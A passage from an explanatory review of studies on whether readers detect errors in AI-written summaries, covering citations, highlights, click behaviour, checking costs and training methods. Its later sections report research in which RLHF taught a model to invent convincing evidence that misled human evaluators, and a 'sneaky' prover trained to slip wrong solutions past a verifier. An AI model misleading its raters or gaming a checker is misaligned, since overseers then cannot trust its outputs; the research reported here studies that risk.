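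The false alarms were more common when the hotel description was long. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers couldn't quickly find a statement, they assumed it wasn't there. If so, a pointer to the right passage would have prevented many of their mistakes.

### Links in medical notes

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested such pointers on medical notes. GPT-4 first writes an abstractive, plain-language summary of a doctor's note, then links phrases in the summary to passages in the note. The interface shows the two texts side by side and highlights the matching passage when a reader points to a phrase in the summary.

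The test used real errors, taken from summaries in which GPT-4 had contradicted the note or added something the note did not establish. In one, GPT-4 wrote that the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the doctor had written that the patient's hypertension was stable and that the current treatment should continue. A patient who didn't know the word "hypertension" might never find that line without the link, which goes directly to it.

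Twenty people completed the study, most of them from a council of patients and their families. Each answered four questions about notes with faulty summaries, two with links and two without. They then answered four similar questions about notes whose summaries and links doctors had verified. Every question had five options, and participants had to tick all the correct ones, so a random guess would be right only about 3% of the time.

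| Summaries | Correct without links | Correct with links |
|---|---|---|
| With errors | 12.5% (5 of 40 answers) | 70% (28 of 40) |
| Verified by doctors | 75% (30 of 40) | 90% (36 of 40) |

The improvement on faulty summaries was very unlikely to be chance, but the improvement on verified summaries was not statistically significant. Participants also worked faster with links. The average time for a question about a faulty summary fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.8.

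The table also shows that, without links, people answered 62.5 percentage points fewer questions correctly when the summary was faulty than when it was sound. With links, the difference was 20 points. This comparison is rough because the two sets used different questions and participants knew that doctors had verified the second set. Still, it suggests that people without links mostly believed the summary, even though a typical note was only about 300 words long.

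Participants were about as confident in their answers when they got one in eight right as when they got seven in ten right, and the difference in confidence was not significant. A reader who checks the source only when something feels doubtful would therefore miss many errors.

The size of the gain is unlikely to carry over to ordinary reading. The sample was small, and each person saw only four faulty summaries. More importantly, the researchers wrote the questions so that people could answer them only by noticing and resolving a disagreement between the summary and the note. Someone reading at home has no such question to direct them to the faulty phrase. Checking a whole summary also takes much longer than answering one question. The two doctors who verified and corrected the summaries typically spent 10 to 25 minutes on one summary of about 150 words and its links.

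Of the 159 links that experts reviewed, 129 were completely right, 18 joined phrases with slightly different meanings, and 12 were wrong. Many of the wrong links were attached to invented claims, which have no true match in the note. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that such a link could make an unsupported claim look supported.

Three participants found the links less useful when the summary and the note used nearly the same words. In a quote-anchored summary, every quotation would match the source's wording. A link from a quotation still lets the reader check the context, but much of the gain in this study probably came from comparing two different wordings. The gain may be smaller for summaries that stay close to the source.

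### Full article, paragraphs or explanation

The patients in the previous study had the whole note on the screen as well as the links. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues on articles about threatened animals, each reader had only one kind of help: the full article, three retrieved paragraphs or a model's explanation. Each group of 54 people used its kind of help to judge 15 details, such as where a study took place or what it found.

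The model that extracted the details had made no mistakes, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong versions. These made up about 30% of the details people saw. One article reported that leaving food for predators had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillies (large grouse) from 53% to 22%. In the wrong version, the feeding had raised breeding success by 35%.

The three groups' overall accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 85.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant. But a person can reach the same accuracy by accepting too many wrong details or by rejecting too many right ones. The published averages make it possible to calculate how often each happened. Let *r* be the share of right details that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong details that they accepted:

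> acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*
>
> accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *r* and gives:

> *w* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the full article, *w* is (0.715 − 0.857 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 26%, so people with the article caught about 74% of the wrong details. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Details accepted | Wrong details caught | Right details rejected |
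|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the details were wrong in every group, so the results are approximate. Irons and colleagues plot accuracy on wrong details without printing the values, but their statistical tests are consistent with the calculated figures. The group with explanations did significantly worse than both others, and it trailed the paragraph group by more than it trailed the article group. Irons and colleagues report no significant difference between the paragraph and article groups, so the paragraph group's seven-point advantage could be due to chance.

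The paragraphs did make people more suspicious generally. Readers given paragraphs accepted significantly fewer details than those given the full article, and by the calculation they rejected 16% of the correct ones, compared with 9%. As with false alarms from software, these wrong rejections can outnumber the errors caught when errors are rare. If readers judged 1,000 sentences, 50 of them wrong, at these rates, those with full articles would catch 37 errors and reject 87 correct sentences, while those with paragraphs would catch 40 and reject 151. Real readers would probably become less suspicious if they rarely found an error, so the example shows the direction of the problem but not its size.

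A reader who doubts a claim after reading the paragraphs can normally open the full source, but the people in this group couldn't. Checking the source would have used up some of the time they saved. If they had spent another 45.8 seconds on every detail they rejected, their average would have been about 49 seconds, slightly longer than using the article from the start. In practice the second look might be quicker, because the reader would already know what to look for.

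Accuracy on short facts, such as a location or the technology used, did not depend on the type of support. People did worse on details that combined several pieces of information, such as a list of threats or a main finding. On these, they were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. They also seemed more accurate with the full article than with the paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

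People given paragraphs were especially likely to reject the combined details. Irons and colleagues cautiously suggest that people preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm all of it. This could be a common problem in summaries, whose sentences often combine information from several places.

The explanations failed for a different reason. The researchers had told the model to justify each detail, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued that a detail was wrong. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. So the result applies to explanations that mostly support the answer. An explanation that gave the case for and against might do less harm.

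The explanations increased people's trust in the model that had extracted the details, which they rated 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the paragraph group. They did not trust the explanations themselves more than the other groups trusted the articles or paragraphs. They were no more or less confident in their own judgements than the other groups, although they missed more than half of the errors.

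When evidence is spread over many documents, their arrangement on screen could also affect what readers catch. Xu and colleagues tested three arrangements with 18 people, using a collection of 60 news documents each time. All three linked claims to passages and showed a program's verdict on each claim. On average, people completed 6.3 of ten tasks correctly with the documents in a plain row, and 8.6 with the documents on a map, arranged by topic or by their relation to the summary. Almost all of the gain came from tasks about which topics and documents the summary covered. The arrangement made little difference to finding claims that the documents contradicted or didn't support, perhaps because the links and verdicts already led people to the evidence.

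### Search results beside an answer

AI products often show web pages, rather than a selected passage, beside an answer. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this setup with 560 people, using the same kinds of correct and invented answers as the warning study. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5.

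| Type of answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtle invention | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Blatant invention | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search made people rate the inventions as less accurate. Without search results, correct answers scored 0.32 points higher than subtle inventions. The gap grew to 0.62 points with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Even with search results, subtle inventions scored about 3.4 on average, closer to "accurate" than to "inaccurate".

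Only people who searched for themselves rated the correct answers significantly higher. About 91% of the search results in both groups included at least one correct answer, so better pages don't explain the difference. People may accept confirmation more readily when they find it themselves than when it comes with the answer.

People also rated the system lower when it showed search results, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 without them. The researchers attribute this to people noticing more of the system's mistakes, and perhaps to the extra reading. A company that looked only at user ratings could therefore conclude that the feature had failed, even though it had helped people judge the answers.

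Kim and colleagues measured how links affected people's decisions. Some of Theta's answers came with links to three web pages, some with a paragraph explaining the answer, and some with both.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

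Links alone helped with both right and wrong answers, even though participants opened one only about a quarter of the time. The linked pages were relevant and generally accurate, so someone who opened one could find evidence against a wrong answer. In written comments, 45 participants said they had overruled Theta when the pages contradicted it.

An explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to links removed most of the links' benefit on wrong answers. An abstractive summary with citations may have a similar weakness, because its fluent supporting detail can persuade readers before they look at the evidence.

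Links also gave some people false confidence. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants rated their confidence at 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without. Some wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they had links, but they still accepted 68.2% of them.

Readers can sometimes spot an error from the text alone. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People relied less on these explanations than on consistent ones. If a summary keeps the source's figures, readers have the same chance to notice a conclusion that doesn't fit them.

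*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) separated evidence from a machine's opinion more directly, in a fact-checking experiment where people judged whether statements were accurate with various kinds of help from an AI assistant. When the assistant's own judgement was right, showing people only the evidence it had found, along with search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its judgement was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference. No other form of help achieved both results. But the assistant could collect good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so the experiment doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence.

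### When highlights hide errors

Highlights can speed up checking and still make errors harder to catch. In the *HoT* experiment, the model marked facts in a question and the parts of its answer that relied on them. The checkers were 63 students, who had up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. The time saving described earlier came with a large drop in error detection:

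| Answers shown | Average time | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |

Scores varied widely between students. With about 31 in each group, the gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the loss on wrong answers is less likely to be.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that highlights improve overall accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 answers are wrong. Without highlights, students would reject 19 right answers and accept about three wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject 14 right answers and accept four or five wrong ones. They would make fewer mistakes in total but miss more errors. For someone checking a medical summary, accepting an error is usually worse than rechecking a correct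 statement.

The highlights probably misled people because they showed only where the facts came from. The questions involved arithmetic and reading, and a model can copy every number correctly but still do the wrong calculation. The highlights would help readers confirm the numbers but not find the mistake. The links in the basketball summaries that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

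The medical notes were different because the linked passage often contradicted the summary, so a reader who followed the link could see the error. A link or highlight therefore seems to help when the summary misstates a fact, but when the summary copies the facts correctly and draws the wrong conclusion, the match with the source can reassure the reader.

### The missing comparison

No one seems to have put errors into extractive, quote-anchored and abstractive summaries of the same documents and counted how many of them readers caught. Irons and colleagues point out that even comparisons between types of supporting evidence are rare. For now, the only evidence on whether quotations help readers detect errors in summaries is indirect, from studies of links, retrieved passages and highlights.

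A fair test would be hard to design, because the same error can't occur naturally in all three kinds of summary. A researcher can change "not significant" to "significant" in an abstractive summary and produce an ordinary mistake. The same change inside quotation marks produces a false quotation, which software could catch before anyone read it. Extractive summaries typically suffer from omissions and broken connections, and a reader may have to look well beyond the linked passage to find them.

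A better measure might be the number of errors left after someone has checked the summary, which depends on how many there were and what share the reader missed. In the answers that Worledge and colleagues collected from GPT-4, citations did not fully support 3.1% of the sentences in the quoted version and 13.8% in the abstractive version. Readers of the abstractive version would have to catch about 78% of these errors to leave as few as the quoted version had before any checking.

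Among the best-supported readers, people with retrieved paragraphs caught about 81% of the wrong details in the animal articles, and the four selected readers who used GenAudit caught 79.4% of the errors in news summaries. By this measure, quotations may help mainly by leaving fewer errors to catch. But the measure doesn't count omissions or misleading selections.

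## Do readers check when nobody asks them to?

Readers seldom check unless someone asks them to. In the experiments described so far, people compared claims with evidence because that was their task, and many still missed errors. In ordinary searches in March 2025, US adults who were shown a machine-written summary above Google's results clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits.

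### How often people open the sources

The 1% comes from Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, who recorded a month of web browsing by 900 consenting adults. About 18% of their searches produced an "AI Overview", Google's name for these summaries. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with a summary (26% against 16%). The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the type of search and each person's habits. But Google decided which searches got a summary, so we can't tell from the data whether the summaries caused the differences.

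The true rate may be slightly above 1%. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April, when Google may have cited different pages than in March. But some of the people who clicked probably wanted to read more, not to check anything.

People say they click far more often than this. *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, asked people who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week how often they clicked through. 33% said always or often, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. These figures are hard to reconcile with browsing data, though the institute considers the two broadly in line. Even if the 33% clicked in only one search in five and nobody else ever clicked, people would click in about 7% of visits. Some respondents may have been thinking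 of ordinary search results, and some probably remembered clicking more often than they did.

A later survey, reported in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that only 4% of people in 27 markets always or often click through from chatbots to original news sources. That percentage includes everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share was 42%, as Press Gazette reported from the same survey. According to The Decoder, 44% of the chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts, and 51% want more detail.

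People may ignore an answer's sources even when they have to judge its accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots but didn't mention the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students were still satisfied with most of the chatbots, usually rating them above 4 out of 5.

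### Close enough

Many people who get news from AI know that it makes mistakes. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews that Nick Hagar and colleagues at Northwestern University conducted with 20 people. All 20 preferred AI to going directly to news publishers. They knew the answers were imperfect but thought a quick, condensed reply was worth the risk for most purposes. A separate study of 53 people had similar results, and both groups disliked the ads and paywalls on publishers' sites. Neither sample represents news readers in general.

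Respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey also mentioned speed, and one said the answer was "usually close to what I'm looking for". Many said they checked elsewhere when it mattered. Hagar's participants likewise turned to established news outlets for serious stories.

Some readers also used citations as a shortcut. They looked for names such as CNN beside an answer, often without opening the link, and reasoned that if they trusted CNN they could trust the AI, which is true only if the AI accurately reports what CNN said.

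### Citations that nobody reads

Citations can reassure people who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 US adults, who read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines. Reference links made people trust the text more and made them more willing to share it. Invented or broken links worked as well as valid ones. The paper's main text doesn't give the size of the effect, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics. One benefit of the links was that people clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

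In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. Its answers came with no citations, one or five. Some people got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from other participants' questions. Average trust was 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. After adjustment for differences between participants, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. The resulting gain of about 0.13 points for random citations could easily be due to chance.

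Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%). Pointing at a citation to see its web address was enough to count as checking.

But visible evidence can also lower trust when it doesn't match the claim. When people had checked an answer's random citations, they rated their trust in it at 7.55 on average, no higher than for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant web address may have removed the reassurance, but people who already had doubts may also have been more likely to check. People's trust in the chatbot's next answers did not fall after they had checked a random citation.

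Citations can thus reassure the many readers who don't check them, though checking makes some readers more cautious. How often a chatbot cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers to news questions and got 85% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 85% and got 94% right.

Unlike a bare link, a quotation puts the evidence on the page, so a reader can notice a mismatch without clicking. But a reader can't tell by looking whether a quotation is genuine.

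### Colour-coded quotations

Software can check whether a quotation is genuine and show the result. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 26 creative professionals, including film-makers, journalists and game writers. The participants used an assistant that drew its answers from 162 research documents on climate storytelling. Each person spent 20 minutes developing story ideas with each of two versions of the assistant, without being told to check anything.

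Both versions supported their answers with quotations and numbered badges that opened the source. One showed the quotations as plain text. The other underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the source, and clicking a quotation opened the source at that passage.

| Average per person | Plain quotations | Underlined quotations | Statistically significant? |
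|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers on citations | 3.5 | 21.4 | Yes |
| Source views | 1.8 | 2.6 | No |
| Time spent in sources | 105 seconds | 192 seconds | No |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Ease of checking, out of 7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | No |

The sixfold rise in hovers is less impressive than it looks, because 525 of the 555 hovers in the underlined version were on the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. The other 30 were on the badges, about 1.2 per person, compared with 3.5 in the plain version. Some hovers may also have been accidental, as people moved the cursor across the text.

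The colours seem to have directed readers' attention to where it was needed. Among people who hovered over both weakly and strongly matched quotations, the weakly matched ones got an average of 3.2 hovers each, compared with 0.9 for the strongly matched ones. The number of people who opened at least one source also rose, from 11 to 17 of the 26.

The warnings were usually correct. The software flagged 84 of 1,340 quotations in yellow or red, and Xu and colleagues confirmed that 79 of those 84 were wrong. The model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The researchers did not review the 1,256 green quotations. An 80% match was enough for green, so a quotation missing a "not" could have been marked green.

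Trust rose even though at least one quotation in 17 was wrong. People may have been right to trust the system more, since it now marked many of its errors. But most of what they saw was green, and even a genuine quotation may not support its claim. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether people noticed the errors or ended up with fewer of them in their final scripts.

Colour-coding can lower trust. Li and Aral highlighted text by how confident the AI supposedly was in it, and trust fell even when some highlights signalled high confidence.

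### Less trust, same edits

A display that draws attention to missing support can make readers more sceptical without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an answer into claims and shows each beside the matching claims and evidence from research papers. It also marks unsupported claims and lists points the answer left out. The comparison version only linked sentences to source passages.

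Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited two machine-written drafts of about 300 words each, one with PaperTrail and one without it. The drafts discussed four papers on Mars exploration, and the researchers could ask a chatbot about them. Their average trust in the model was significantly lower with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than without it (4.22). But they left about the same share of the draft unchanged (75% with PaperTrail and 73% without it).

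Those percentages measure how many words people changed, not how many errors they corrected. Adding a missing "not" to a 300-word draft would fix a serious mistake but still leave over 99% of the text unchanged. PaperTrail could therefore have led to better edits without increasing their number. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the edited texts.

Lack of time was probably part of the problem. The researchers had about 20 minutes for each task, the papers were 11 to 16 pages long, and the system was slow. More than half mentioned time pressure, and one said it had made them depend on the AI more. The researchers also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the simpler version (4.48 compared with 5.05).

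The results leave out 12 of the 38 people who completed the study. Some of the 12 had spent less than ten minutes on each task and hadn't used the checking features. Excluding such people makes sense in a test of those features, but many ordinary readers probably behave the same way.

### Influence without credit

A summary can influence readers even when they prefer other sources. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people the descriptions of four Amazon products, followed by an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in either order. The researchers had edited real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each. People rated the product again after each new piece of information.

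The summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. Yet people consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite happened in only about 5%.

This isn't quite evidence that AI summaries influence people who distrust them. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they asked participants which source was most helpful, not which one they trusted. Some participants wrote that they trusted people more than AI, but others may have preferred the reviews for their detail.

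Reading the reviews could also correct a first impression from the summary. When the two disagreed, the reviews moved people's ratings more than the summary did. But everyone in the experiment saw the reviews, while someone who reads a summary and never opens the source has only the first impression.

### What checking costs

Not checking can be a reasonable choice. Suppose a 160-word summary makes ten claims, each with a quotation, and a reader needs 20 seconds to check one. At 240 words a minute, reading the summary takes 40 seconds and checking all ten claims takes another 200, for a total of four minutes. In that time, the reader could get through 960 words of the source instead.

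Reading a 700-word news story is quicker than checking a summary of it, and also shows the reader what the summary left out. A 6,000-word report takes 25 minutes to read, so the reader can check every claim in the summary and still save 21 minutes.

The result depends heavily on how long each check takes. In Slobodkin and colleagues' study, workers needed 22 seconds when the citation was a short passage and 47 seconds when it was a whole document. In Xu and colleagues' study, people using the underlined quotations spent about 75 seconds on each source they opened, though they may have been looking for ideas rather than errors.

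| Time per check | Summary plus ten checks | Source that takes equally long to read |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4 minutes | 960 words |
| 47 seconds | 8.5 minutes | 2,040 words |
| 75 seconds | 13 minutes | 3,160 words |

When a source is shorter than the length in the last column, checking every claim in its summary takes longer than reading the source.

Checking three of the ten claims takes only a minute. A random sample of three will usually miss a single error, since it has only a 30% chance of including the wrong claim. If three of the ten claims are wrong, the sample has a 71% chance of including at least one of them.

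It's often better to choose claims by what a mistake would cost. A check is worth making when

> *p* × *d* × *L* > *t*

where *p* is the probability that the claim is wrong, *d* is the probability that the reader would notice, *L* is the time that the mistake would cost, and *t* is the time the check takes. Suppose that one claim in 20 is wrong and the reader notices 80% of the errors they check. A 20-second check is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than 20 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. Someone reading about a distant election out of curiosity may lose nothing by being wrong. For a patient reading about the dose of a drug, the check is obviously worth 20 seconds.

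Software warnings affect which sentences are worth checking. In the earlier example with 50 errors in 1,000 sentences, about 30% of flagged sentences were wrong, so checking one is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about 83 seconds of the reader's time. Among the sentences that the software cleared, one in 87 was wrong, so the threshold rises to about 36 minutes.

To use this rule, a reader needs to know roughly how often the summaries are wrong, and someone who never checks can't find out. A person who uses the same tool every day could check three random claims in each of 20 summaries. Checking all 60 would take 20 minutes. If every claim were right, the reader could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 20 of the tool's claims is wrong, provided they would have recognized an error.

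## Can models be trained to write summaries people can check?

Developers can train models to quote more, attach better evidence and write solutions that people can follow. Nearly all the published experiments cover question answering or school mathematics, so the evidence for summaries is indirect. The usual training method also depends on human raters who, like other readers, have little time, often prefer reworded text and miss errors. If a developer rewards whatever raters like, the errors that remain may be the hardest to see.

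### One round of training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two summaries of the same source, and raters choose the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score a summary by how much people would like it.
3. Training makes high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the way the model wrote before.

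Suppose that a model writes two summaries of the invented knee trial equally often. One is fluent but wrong: "Over twelve weeks, the drug relieved knee pain significantly better than placebo." The other is correct but clumsy:

> The report says that "pain had fallen in 61% of patients on the drug and 55% on placebo" and that "the difference was not statistically significant".

Suppose 30% of raters notice the error in the fluent summary and choose the clumsy one, while 80% of the other raters choose the fluent one. The fluent summary then wins 56% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.8).

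In the standard formula, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the fluent summary wins, here ln(0.56 ÷ 0.44), or about 0.24. If training runs to its end, it multiplies the odds that the model writes the fluent summary by e^(gap ÷ *β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty for change. With *β* at 0.1, even odds become about 11 to 1, so the model writes the wrong summary 92% of the time, although only 56% of raters preferred it.

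Training on ratings does remove errors, but mainly the obvious ones. If 80% of raters noticed an error, the summary containing it would win only 16% of comparisons, and training would nearly eliminate such errors.

The example also shows why helping raters notice errors could matter a great deal. Training stops favoring the fluent summary once more than 37.5% of raters notice the error. Raising detection from 30% to 40% would be a modest gain for readers, but in this example it would make training favor the other summary.

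### Three minutes for a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes people worse at judging answers. A small model, Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for each choice. One reward model imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and a more general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies.

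The 35 evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, using the passage and the argument. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They did not know whether an argument came from the model before or after training.

| Reward model | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
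|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

After training, evaluators' approval rates rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, their judgments were then less accurate than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes before and after training, so the change was not simply due to their spending less time.

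The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its evidence looked better. In answer to a question about open-access publishing, it invented quotations with precise sums for the British and American economies, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The untrained model invented evidence too, but people more often found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical.

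*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later found serious problems in the earlier paper's training setup. The evaluators had whole passages, but the model received less than a tenth of a typical passage during training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

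Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage, as in the original setup, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result evidently depends on the setup.

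The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten texts during training. The researchers wrote that they had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Many people who might rate summaries do lack that time, but this explanation limits the finding to training in which nobody consults the source, a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test with people, so it is still unknown whether the 28% of answers that stayed wrong had become harder to catch.

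### Rewarding a supporting quotation

One remedy is to have raters judge the evidence along with the answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind did this with a question-answering system called GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Each answer had a short claim and one quotation from a web page or a supplied document. As the model wrote the quotation, software restricted it to wording from the source.

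Raters marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a sensible reply, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on about 33,000 of these comparisons and used it both for further training and to pick the best of many candidate answers.

| Version of GopherCite | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
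|---|---|---|
| Trained only on good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained only on good examples, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The figures show the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. Human answers with evidence scored 83.5% on the factual questions. Each set had only about 120 questions, so the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the gain from picking among candidates is too large to be explained that way. When the system declined to answer the lowest-scoring 30% of questions, its results rose above 90% on one set and 80% on the other.

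To achieve this gain, the system had to write up to 64 answers for each one it showed. On questions that needed an explanation, though, raters found the reinforcement-trained model's answers less plausible as the number of candidates grew. They preferred its explanations to popular Reddit answers that included links in only 42.9% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

Raters could also accept a quotation that didn't really support the claim. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues present this answer as supported but untrue. It arguably fails the "according to" test as well, because the page describes the slogan without claiming it is literally true. On a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, raters found 59.3% of the system's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful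 and informative.

### Rewarding copied words

Software can give the reward without raters if the goal is simply more quotation. Quote-Tuning, the method in *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024), scores a text by the share of its 25-character sequences that also occur in Wikipedia. The model writes several answers to a question, software pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one.

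Llama 2 7B's score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those used in training. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers from the untrained model reached only 50.4% and took much more computation. In one example, the untrained model said LeBron James had won more Most Valuable Player awards than any other basketball player. The trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won the award "a record six times", according to Wikipedia.

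Automatic measures of fluency and answer quality mostly stayed about the same or improved, but scores on four tests of general ability fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and the share of informative answers on a test of truthfulness fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. These losses are small, but Zhang, Marone and colleagues did not test whether people could check the answers faster or more accurately. The model quoted from memory, and its answers had no quotation marks or links unless someone added them afterwards.

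A developer could adapt the score to summaries by comparing them with the source instead of Wikipedia. The score would then reward copying, much like the density measure Ladhak and colleagues used for headlines, and would do little to prevent small but serious changes. Suppose a 500-character summary copies the knee trial's report but drops the "not" from "not statistically significant". Of its 476 overlapping sequences, only the 23 around the missing word don't match the report, so the summary still scores about 95%. The score also wouldn't penalize the summary for leaving out the sentence on significance.

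### A weaker model as the reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) rewarded a strong model for writing text that a weaker model could check. The strong model, called the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers. The weaker model, called the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. It was typically trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

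The prover had two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". If *v* is how far a solution's score from the verifier lies above the average, the reward was:

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | +*v* | −*v* |
| Wrong, above-average score | −*v* | +*v* |
| Average score or lower | −1 | −1 |

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the wrong ones that previous verifiers had judged correct. A trick that got wrong solutions past the verifier in one round was therefore less likely to work in the next.

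OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) compared training a model with a verifier to training it only for correct answers. Training only for correct answers made solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model. When the model was trained with a verifier, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round and ended about where they had been before training. However, the model gained only half as much accuracy in mathematics as it did when trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

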